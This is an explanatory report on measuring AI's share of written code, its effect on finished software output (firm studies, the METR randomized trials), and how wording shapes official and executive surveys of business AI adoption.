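To train and test a classifier, the researchers used functions whose origin they knew. The human-written examples were Python functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and later ones from two collections of programming problems with human-written solutions. One language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote new code from the description alone, so the two versions did the same job and differed mainly in who wrote them. The researchers trained the classifier on 80% of the examples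 and tested it on the remaining 20%.

On the test examples the classifier scored 0.964 on a measure called ROC AUC. Given one AI-written function and one human-written one, both picked at random, it would rate the AI function as the more likely to be AI-written about 96 times in 100. It still makes mistakes about individual functions, and over millions of them the mistakes don't cancel out. The researchers corrected for this with a formula:

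estimated AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The true positive rate is the proportion of AI-written functions that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the proportion of human-written functions it flags. If these rates were 90% and 10%, for example, and the classifier flagged 34% of the functions in a sample, the AI share would be (34 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 30%. The correction is accurate only if those rates are. If people's programming style had changed since 2018, so that the classifier flagged 15% of human-written functions, the same 34% would mean an AI share of about 25%.

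Daniotti and colleagues applied the method to 31 million functions written between 2019 and 2024, keeping only those in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines. They covered all the US users they could locate and a sample of 2,000 programmers from each of five other countries. By the end of 2024 the estimated share was about 24% in Germany, 23% in France and 22% in India, but 15% in Russia and 12% in China.

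The low figure for China may be an underestimate. The researchers note that many Chinese programmers use another site, Gitee. Their classifier was also trained on the output of three OpenAI models, so it may have missed code from Chinese models. In the JetBrains survey a year and a half later, developers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as Europeans to generate over 80% of their code with agents. Chinese developers may have overtaken Europeans in the meantime, or the GitHub data may have understated their AI use from the start.

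The researchers call their 30% estimate "remarkably similar" to the shares that Microsoft and Google claimed. The similarity only weakly supports the estimate or the companies' claims, since Google's share for the same four weeks came to 29% or 71%, depending on the formula.

The study ends two months before Claude Code appeared, so its estimate describes the period before coding agents. Running the same classifier on today's code would not be a safe way to update it. Suppose the classifier catches only half of the code written by newer models, while the formula still assumes 90%. If AI wrote 80% of the functions, the classifier would flag 42% and the formula would return 40%, half the true share. Classifiers need new training examples for each generation of models. The 2026 studies of open-source code by Robbes and colleagues and by AI World instead rely on traces that agents leave, which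 are easier to verify but miss any AI use that people don't declare.

### The claim that 41% of all code is AI-generated

Web pages credit the claim that AI writes 41% of all code to different sources, and its origin is unclear. No survey, platform count or detection study discussed so far measures all code. Daniotti and colleagues do report 41%, but only for Python functions in open-source projects in 2024, and only for US programmers who had just joined GitHub. The share for the most experienced was 28%. A writer would have to drop all of these limits to get from the study's figure to "all code". Only the matching number links the claim to the study, and numbers near 40% are common in this field. If the claim was in print before June 2025, when the paper appeared, the paper can't be its source.

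Sonar's 42% figure shows how such a claim can form. The survey question covered code that AI had "generated or significantly assisted", but Sonar (2026) wrote in its online summary that AI "accounts for 42% of committed code", leaving out the assistance. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* then reported that around 42% of developers' code is said to be AI-generated, without mentioning that every respondent already used AI at work. Changing "developers' code" to "all code" would make this a claim about the whole industry.

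The 41% claim is probably too high for all the code that exists in December 2026, because people wrote most of it before these tools appeared. For new code, the claim is more likely too low. JetBrains' respondents already credited agents with about that share in mid-2026, not counting AI-assisted code, and GitHub says growth in agents' pull requests sped up around June.

| Figure | What was counted | Out of what | Period |
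|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (Sonar) | Code "generated or significantly assisted" by AI, by developers' own estimate | Code committed by 979 developers who use AI at work | October 2025 |
| 47% (JetBrains) | Code fully generated by agents, by developers' own estimate | Code that professional developers produced for work in the past month | May–July 2026 |
| Over 40% (GitHub) | Pull requests with a detected agent's first draft | Pull requests on GitHub, public and private | September 2026 |
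| 17.8% (Amplifying) | Pull requests with a public agent mark | The 1,990 most recent public pull requests | 1 December 2026 |
| 5.32% (*a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*) | Commits that declare AI involvement | Commits to 5,682 critical open-source repositories | July 2026 |
| 30.1% (Daniotti and colleagues) | Python functions classed as AI-written, after correction | Python functions by US contributors to open-source projects | End of 2024 |
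| 41% (Daniotti and colleagues) | The same | The same, from newcomers to GitHub only | 2024 |

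## Whether more AI code means more finished software

The share of a company's code written by AI can't show whether the company finishes more software than it would have without AI. Researchers have tried to estimate the difference. Some compare firms or developers that adopted AI tools with others that hadn't yet, while others randomly decide whether AI is allowed on each task.

### Firms that adopted agents at different times

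The widest comparison of firms is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, and include code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, and calendar entries.

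Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted the same tool at different times. If one firm gives its engineers agents in June and another waits until December, the second firm's output in the months between serves as an estimate of what the first's would have been without agents. If the first firm's output rises 30% over those months and the second's rises 10%, they would attribute the 20-point difference to the agents. This works only if the two firms would have grown at the same rate without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the time a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots has little to do with its growth. A firm that rushed its purchase because it had a big project coming would be an exception.

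Assistants, which suggest code or answer questions while an engineer works, had small effects. Agents had larger effects. Firms that adopted them produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. To measure finished software, Chen and Stratton counted the Jira issues that teams resolved and the larger projects they completed. An issue is a single task, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use. Both measures rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. The Slashdot headline *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) is therefore too strong, since a gain of 8%, for example, would fit the data.

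Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average. This suggests that teams weren't taking on bigger tasks, which would have made the same number of issues represent more work.

The researchers trace the missing output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. An agent can draft a change while its user does something else, but a colleague still has to read it before the team merges it.

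Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but for engineers only a fall of more than 13.8%, so they could have missed a sizeable cut. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, did find an effect, on hiring. They studied 5,425 large firms that already held GitHub contracts when the business version of its Copilot assistant went on sale in January 2023. Each contract had a review date fixed before the launch, and an early review meant an early sales pitch, so chance largely determined who heard about Copilot first. Firms that adopted it because of the timing cut technical hiring by an estimated 36%, with a margin of error running from 3% to 65%. Departures didn't change. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

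The two results are compatible. If a firm's yearly hires normally equal 10% of its engineers, hiring 36% fewer leaves it with about 3.6% fewer engineers after a year than it would otherwise have, well inside Chen and Stratton's margin. When Raymond and Dillon used a weaker comparison, between adopters and other firms, Copilot misleadingly seemed to raise the number of software engineers by 1.8%, because the adopters were already growing.

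All 718 firms in Chen and Stratton's study were Jellyfish customers, so they may manage their engineers more closely than most firms do, and the sample leaves out people who build software alone. The result also suits Jellyfish, whose product helps managers find bottlenecks, although the company reviewed the manuscript only to protect proprietary information. Jellyfish's own marketing has been more optimistic about AI than the study, reporting that companies in the top quarter for AI adoption had twice the pull-request throughput of low adopters. But companies that already shipped quickly may have been more likely to adopt AI.

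Other sources give different totals for the same paper because they describe different versions of it. Jellyfish described a preliminary version covering 500 companies, and Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a revision dated 14 November with 655 firms, 445 million events and data up to August 2026. Woodruff thinks the revision supports the view that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

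### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same shrinkage among individuals. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and paired each one who adopted an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active one year earlier. They avoided controls from the same year because people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. Their estimates cover autocomplete and agents that work under a developer's supervision.

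| What the researchers counted | Chen and Stratton: assistants | Chen and Stratton: agents | Demirer and colleagues: autocomplete | Demirer and colleagues: supervised agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% | +11% | +65% |
| Finished software | Issues resolved: no detectable change | Issues resolved: no detectable change, 12% at most | Releases: +10% | Releases: +20% |

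A release is a packaged version of a program that its developers publish for others to use. When Demirer and colleagues combined all the tools, including agents that work unsupervised, they estimated 180% more commits and 30% more releases.

For agents, the two teams' figures for lines of code differ by a factor of about 25. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm that adopted a tool, including engineers who never open it, while Demirer and colleagues count only people who use one. Demirer and colleagues also average each person's percentage change. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The averaging method matters because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% in commits from supervised agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%.

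People also tend to pick up new tools when they are about to be busy. To see how much this could inflate the results, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if all of that were bias, most of the 109% would remain.

The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't grow. The share of new apps that failed to collect ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Their figures also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much of professional programming.

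The choice of measure affects the answer as much as the choice of sample does. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, and a single study typically uses five of them.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence of a large gain comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of records from a mid-sized firm that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

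Not all of that increase can be shown to come from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. This may miss some of AI's effect, because the comparison excludes anything that helped the whole company at once, such as automated reviewing. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Output roughly tripled among heavy users but did not rise among light users.

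The engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

In the same records, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while total output only doubled. The number without the label must therefore have fallen from about 21 per developer each month to about four. AI had taken over most of the old work and added roughly as much again. If engineers had kept doing all their old work by hand, a 90% share would have meant ten times as many pull requests.

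Review became the weak point here too. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mostly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. The rate at which engineers had to reverse merged changes stayed flat. That is reassuring, but the rate would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

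He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with results closer to an upper bound than an industry average. It set no limit on AI spending, which reached $856 per developer a month on Claude Code alone. Gains were 44% in newer codebases and 12% in those from before 2022, though the 12% could be due to chance.

Other studies of pull requests report similar or larger gains. According to Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*, Heilman and colleagues tracked 16,223 developers and found about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding in the weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it. LeadDev describes a University of Chicago study in which companies using the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, merged 39% more pull requests, but the comparison was between 24 companies and eight. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox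 (2026)* cites data from Faros AI in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, while review time rose by 91%.

Critics of studies that find little extra output often object that organisations take time to change. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that firms may be in the early part of a J-curve, where measured productivity falls at first after they adopt a major technology because they divert effort into reorganising. The company that He and colleagues studied supports this view, since it needed ten months to approach its target even with generous funding. Chen and Stratton's bottleneck is also compatible with it, because a firm can reorganise its reviewing. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later stages of the work, an expectation Eastwood also reports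 in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

None of these comparisons can fully rule out that the people who took up AI were about to produce more anyway. Assigning tasks at random removes that problem. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. One of them, Domenic, had 19 tasks of two hours or less, including an update to the code that interprets web addresses. METR randomly chose, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools such as Cursor.

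Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speed-up of about 0.84, where anything below 1 is a slowdown. METR (2026) puts the developers' average overestimate of AI's benefit at 40 percentage points, which means they thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth, even though they had just done the work themselves.

Critics pointed out that the trial had only sixteen developers. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so the trial didn't have to compare one group of eight with another, but its result still describes only experienced programmers working on code they knew well. Some critics blamed the result on unfamiliar tools. Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, stressed in Fortune's report that the trial captured the technology at one moment.

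A participant raised a different problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and he thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later.

### Why the second trial failed

METR began another trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents, and some declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

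This kind of selection hides the largest gains. For example, suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the trial measures a drop from 40 hours to 36, a saving of 10% instead of 50%.

The raw results moved in AI's favour. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no change. METR called the data very weak evidence for the size of any improvement and thought the true gain was probably larger. Some posts wrongly announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects this error.

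Other flaws were less serious. Some participants didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those running several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour, which may have discouraged people for reasons unrelated to AI. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each person does all their tasks with AI or all without. The second design would stop people from holding back tasks, but would probably drive away more of the developers who depend on AI most.

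### What developers think they gain

With trials harder to run, researchers rely more on asking people, and the 2025 result is a reason to be cautious about the answers. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People with AI take on jobs that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in a fraction of the usual time, but the chart may add little value.

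Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could inspect public output from two of them and judged both claims overstated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was recording a slowdown. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the trial involved different people and the survey asked about value, but the survey offers no way to tell who was right.

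### How quickly the results expire

The 19% slowdown was measured with AI tools from the first half of 2025, not those available in December 2026, and the effect can change quickly. Demirer and colleagues followed a group of developers who had all adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The group's gains levelled off during the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in late November. They credit better models more than practice. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite at their company, where gains grew with each developer's accumulated use and AI users pulled no further ahead of non-users after any model release. But that comparison may have missed gains from new models, because very few developers there still worked without AI by then, and a new model that also improved the automated reviewing would have helped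 non-users too.

Estimates that show small gains in finished software are also going out of date. The data in the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper end in March 2026, and agents' share of pull requests on GitHub more than doubled over the next six months.

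## Official business surveys and the effect of question wording

Few employers outside software keep records that show AI's share of the work, so governments ask businesses whether they use AI at all. In the United States the main source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. The Bureau's estimate of the share of firms using AI rose from about 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% two months later, mostly because the Bureau changed a few words in the question.

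### How the Census survey works

Each year the Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register of American firms. It divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the survey every twelve weeks, four or five times in all. The sample covers private employers outside farming, so it excludes self-employed people with no staff. The AI question covers the previous two weeks, and a firm can answer yes, no or "do not know".

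About 20,000 firms answered each round in late 2025. Around 10% of the firms the Bureau contacted responded that winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The response rate was about 16% two winters earlier, in the survey's first months of asking about AI, according to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the Census team's first paper on these questions.

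Firms aren't required to answer the survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, and those that answer may differ from those that don't. Weighting the answers puts states, sectors and size classes in the right proportions, but it can't correct for traits the Bureau doesn't observe, such as enthusiasm for AI. If 12% of AI-using firms replied and only 9% of the others did, a measured rate of 18% would mean a true rate of about 14%. If the response rates were reversed, the true rate would be about 23%. As long as such a bias stays roughly constant, it distorts the measured level of AI use more than its growth.

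The 10% to 11% of respondents who tick "do not know" also lower the rate, because the Bureau keeps them in the denominator. Without them, an 18% rate would become about 20%. Bonney and colleagues defend keeping them, arguing that a firm with plans for AI may be unsure whether anyone there has started using it. Researchers using an older Census survey, covering 2016 to 2018, dropped "do not know" responses, so their figures are not directly comparable with the BTOS rate.

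The Bureau's tests of the questions in the summer of 2023 suggested that people who didn't know their firm's technical plans would choose "do not know". The most common difficulty was deciding what qualifies as AI, and the Bureau responded by linking each AI question to a definition.

### From "goods or services" to "any business function"

The Bureau has used three versions of the question since 2023.

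| What the question asked about | Rounds | First reading | Last or latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to autumn 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of its business functions | Since 19 October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The U.S. Census Bureau deliberately kept the original wording narrow because it wanted to count significant use. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts production with simple tasks such as drafting emails. A shop that used AI only for advertising or accounts had good reason to answer no. Bonney and colleagues acknowledged that the survey would probably miss incidental use and AI hidden inside services that a firm buys.

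On 17 November 2025 the Bureau switched to "any of its business functions" and kept the two-week window and the list of examples. This is close to a natural experiment, in which one factor changes and the others stay much the same. Some firms will have started using AI between the last reading under the old wording and the first under the new, a gap that the autumn's government shutdown helped to create. But the old series had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month and the new one has risen by about 0.7, so real growth can explain only a point or so of the seven-point jump.

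Among the industries with the largest increases, the rate rose by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services, which include lawyers, accountants and consultants, and by 7.5 points, or 159%, in manufacturing, according to Allen. The manufacturing figures imply an increase from just under 5% to about 12%. A consultancy that drafts its reports with AI is using AI to produce its service, so many such firms could already answer yes to the old question. A factory that used AI for invoices and marketing but not on the production line could answer yes only under the new wording.

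The change broke the continuous series, which is why one Census economist who spoke to Ramp opposed it. Comparing the 3.7% rate in September 2023 with the 25% rate in late 2026 would suggest that AI use rose almost sevenfold. But the rate grew by a factor of 2.7 under the first question and 1.4 under the second, and multiplying the two gives a little less than a fourfold increase. That figure leaves out growth during the gap between the two questions, and it assumes that AI use in offices grew in proportion to AI use in production, which nobody measured.

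Even the broader wording misses some use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the Bureau's winter 2025–26 supplement to the survey, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but 23% had workers who used it in their tasks. A manager whose staff use a chatbot to tidy up letters may not count that as using AI in a business function.

### What Europe's question implies about the old American figure

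For two years researchers puzzled over why 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI on the job while only 5% to 7% of American firms said they did. Some early papers took the low firm figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through business. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that most of the gap came from the wording of the survey question, citing Europe as evidence.

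Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates a survey of firms in 32 countries. The survey lists eight AI technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, rather than asking one general question about AI. It asks whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose, and what it uses them for, so researchers can calculate both a broad rate and a production-only rate from the same answers. On average, the broad rate is five times the production-only rate. Only about 21% of the EU firms that use AI apply it to production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales and 31% in organising the business.

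In the first quarter of 2025, about 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, against an EU average of about 4%. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. Europe had looked ahead because the narrow American rate was compared with the broad European one.

When the Bureau asked American firms the broader question, 17% reported using AI, half the rate predicted from the European pattern. Under that pattern, the old figure of 7% would correspond to a broad rate of 34%, about five times as high. The gap is larger if the calculation starts from the 10% of October 2025, which predicts a broad rate of 45%.

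The new question may explain part of the shortfall. A single general question with a few examples probably prompts fewer people to say yes than a list of eight technologies, where they may recognize a tool they use. The Bureau found higher rates in its own supplements, which used longer lists of technologies or business functions. Excluding firms with fewer than ten staff from the American data, as the European survey does, makes little difference, so the smallest firms do not explain the shortfall.

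The European multiplier may also be too large for the American question. Eurostat's respondents see production listed beside marketing, accounting and other items, so they will tend to use it only for making things. American respondents saw only "producing goods or services", and a firm that sells advice or advertising could count most of its work as that. Allen's industry figures fit this reading, since they imply a rate of about 23% for professional services under the old wording, and five times that would be more than 100%.

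The change of wording is therefore the safer basis for a correction. It suggests that the old question missed at least four in ten of the firms that would have answered yes to a broader one. The 34% figure is extrapolated from other countries, and the true figure for early 2025 was probably lower.

### The question about "Super Intelligence"

In the round that began on 19 October 2026, the Bureau asks whether the business used "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of its functions, with a note in brackets that this is the new name for AI. Willison, a programmer, quotes the Bureau's notice, which gives Executive Order 14434 of September 2026 as the reason. The examples now include "generative SI for marketing, product design, or coding" and customer-service agents, instead of the "machine learning" and "natural language processing" listed in the Bureau's announcement of December 2025.

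These changes could push the answers in opposite directions. Superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than any human, so a manager whose staff use a chatbot for routine letters might hesitate to say the business uses it, even with the old name in brackets. But the new examples describe what offices do with AI more plainly than the old ones did.

So far, any net effect of the new wording is too small to see. The last reading under the old wording was 24.6%, and Kent Applied lists the first two under the new wording as 24.2% and 25.0%. The initial fall of 0.4 points is well within the usual variation, since the rate fell by 1.4 points between two rounds in the winter of 2026 with no change in the question.

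A better test is to compare each reading with the one from twelve weeks earlier. The panels rotate, so the same firms were last surveyed then, six rounds before, unless the yearly redraw of the sample fell in between. On that basis the two new readings are up by 2.4 and 2.6 points. For each of the last six rounds under the old wording, the twelve-week rise was between 1.8 and 3.2 points, so the series is growing about as fast as it did before the change.

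The effect of the new wording is harder to judge in smaller groups. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed. The new wording may have caused the drop, but the rate had also risen nearly three points in the previous round. The Bureau's notice doesn't estimate the effect, and two rounds are too few to determine it.

### AI use by size of firm

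In Willison's averages for the last six rounds under the old name, up to 4 October 2026, firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen, so use doesn't rise steadily with firm size.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

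A twelve-week average is steadier than a single reading, but it lags when the rate is rising. Across all firms, the same six rounds average 23.3%, while the latest round was 24.6%. The current rate in most size classes is therefore probably at least a percentage point above the figure in the table.

The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use rose among firms with at least 20 staff between December 2025 and May 2026 but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. The share of firms with one to four employees using AI then rose from under 20% in May to an average above 23% by the autumn, so the earlier result didn't mean that small businesses had stopped adopting it.

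The 18% rate for the winter of 2025–26 becomes 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, between 50% and 60% used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most commonly sales and marketing.

Applying the October rates in the table to Allen's figures for how many people work at firms of each size gives an employment-weighted rate of about 34%, a rough update of the 32%. This is almost certainly too low. Last winter, firms with 250 or more staff had a rate of about 30% and smaller firms had lower ones, so the same method would have given at most 30%, but the measured rate was 32%. The very largest employers must therefore use AI more than other firms with 250 or more staff, and a correct figure for October 2026 would be several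 points above 34%.

The survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate. In early 2024, 6.6% expected to be using it that autumn, and the actual rate, inferred from Allen's growth figures, was about 5.7%. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to be using it within six months, in line with the actual rate at the end of June. The 2026 expectations were too low. No more than 23% of firms in any round from December to May expected to be using AI within six months, but 24.6% were using it by early October.

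### The chart that showed large firms retreating

In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. It showed the BTOS rate for each size class, averaged over six rounds. The rate for firms with 250 or more staff fell from a peak of around 14% in July to about 12% by August.

Few large firms respond to any one round of BTOS. Unlike many of the Bureau's surveys, it doesn't give them a higher chance of selection, and they made up only 2.2% of responses in late 2025, or about 440 firms a round. If the number was similar that summer, chance alone could move a single reading by about three points in either direction. Averaging six rounds narrows that to about 1.3 points, before allowing for the survey's weights, which usually widen it. A two-point fall is therefore close to what chance can produce. A fall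 that size is also more likely to appear by chance when the reader picks the line that dropped most from a chart of seven.

The fall may still have been real. Allen found that growth in adoption across all firms slowed in the second quarter of 2025, although the adoption rate still rose by 68% over the year to September. Readers could reasonably have concluded from the data available at the time that growth was slowing, at least for firms as a whole.

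The later figures rule out a lasting decline in AI use among large firms. Under the broader question, the share using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October. Because that series begins in November 2025, it can't show whether the summer dip was noise or a brief pause. The old question also covered only production, so the chart left out large firms' use of AI in marketing, administration or IT.

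### Britain's two official measures

British official figures for AI use are higher than the American ones. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), published in October, draws on 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* that 32% were using at least one AI technology, up from 16% in the previous survey. Over the same months, the American BTOS figures ranged from 17.5% to 19.8%.

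The doubling is too large to be sampling error, which is a percentage point or two for a survey of this size. The baseline comes from *AI Adoption Research*, for which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025. As the measured rate doubled, the share of businesses that said AI was not relevant to them fell from 51% to 38%. Some of those businesses will have started using AI. Others may only have realised that a tool they already had counts as AI, which would raise the measured rate without any change in how they work.

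It is less clear why the British rate is so much higher than the American one. The British survey counts a business that uses any AI technology, and telephone interviewers can help respondents who aren't sure what qualifies. American firms answer a general question online about their AI use over two weeks. "Do not know" answers explain little of the difference, since removing them would add only about two points to the American rate. British firms may also use AI more, but two surveys with such different methods can't establish that.

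A second British series, from the Office for National Statistics, covers a longer period. It measures the share of firms with ten or more employees that report using at least one AI technology. That share rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026). The British rate was about three times the American one in September 2023 and 1.6 times as high by the second half of June 2026, when the BTOS reading was 21.7%. The change in the American question makes the catch-up look larger than it was. If the old question had stayed in place and its reading had risen in proportion to the new one's, it would have been between 12% and 13% in June, and the British rate would still have been almost three times as high.

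Neither series measures how much businesses rely on AI. The average adopter in the Office for National Statistics survey used 1.6 AI tools. Ingham reports that 14% of businesses in the government's telephone survey considered AI tools of high or critical importance to their operations. If that is a share of all businesses, nearly half of those using AI consider it that important, but if it is a share of users only, fewer than one in twenty British businesses do.

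## Executive surveys and payment records, and why adoption rates differ

The rate of business AI use is two to four times higher in executive surveys and payment records than in the Census Bureau's data. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, with 89% of McKinsey's respondents working for organisations that regularly use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found a rate of 69% across four countries and 78% in the United States, where their data come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's monthly panel of executives. The share of Ramp's customers that paid for AI was 55.9% in September 2026. It reached 56.8% in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist.

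| Source | Rate | What counts as use | Out of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 89% | Regular use in at least one business function | 1,719 people in 97 countries | May–June 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | 78% | Current use of any of seven AI technologies | 1,032 US executives' firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | The same | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025–January 2026 |
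| Ramp | 55.9% | Any payment for an AI product in the month | More than 85,000 US customers | September 2026 |
| Census Bureau | 24.6% | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | Representative sample of US employers | September–October 2026 |

Nobody has audited any of these rates, but they overlap enough in place and time to serve as checks on one another.

### Who answers for the firm

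McKinsey's 89% is a share of the people surveyed, most of them senior. Of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs, 44% hold top posts such as chief executive or finance chief, and another 28% are executives or senior managers. More than a third of all respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, though very few firms are that large.

McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world economic output but does not adjust for firm size. The weighting hardly affects the headline figure, since 1,521 of the 1,719 respondents, or 88.5% unweighted, said that their organisation regularly uses AI. More importantly, McKinsey's description of its method gives no response rate and does not say whom it invited, so readers cannot tell whether people interested in AI were more likely to answer.

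The rising line in McKinsey's chart also combines several definitions of AI adoption. In 2018 and 2019 McKinsey counted organisations that had embedded an AI capability in their processes or products. From 2020 it counted those that had adopted AI in a business function, and from 2025 those that regularly used AI in one. The rate fell from 58% to 50% when the definition changed in 2020, and it seems unlikely that so many organisations gave up AI that year.

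Organisations can also count as using AI in "at least one function" while they are still testing it. Among organisations that use AI, 22% are still experimenting, 34% are running pilots, and 44% are scaling it across the enterprise. The last group is about 39% of all respondents. The share is 54% at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue and about a third at smaller ones.

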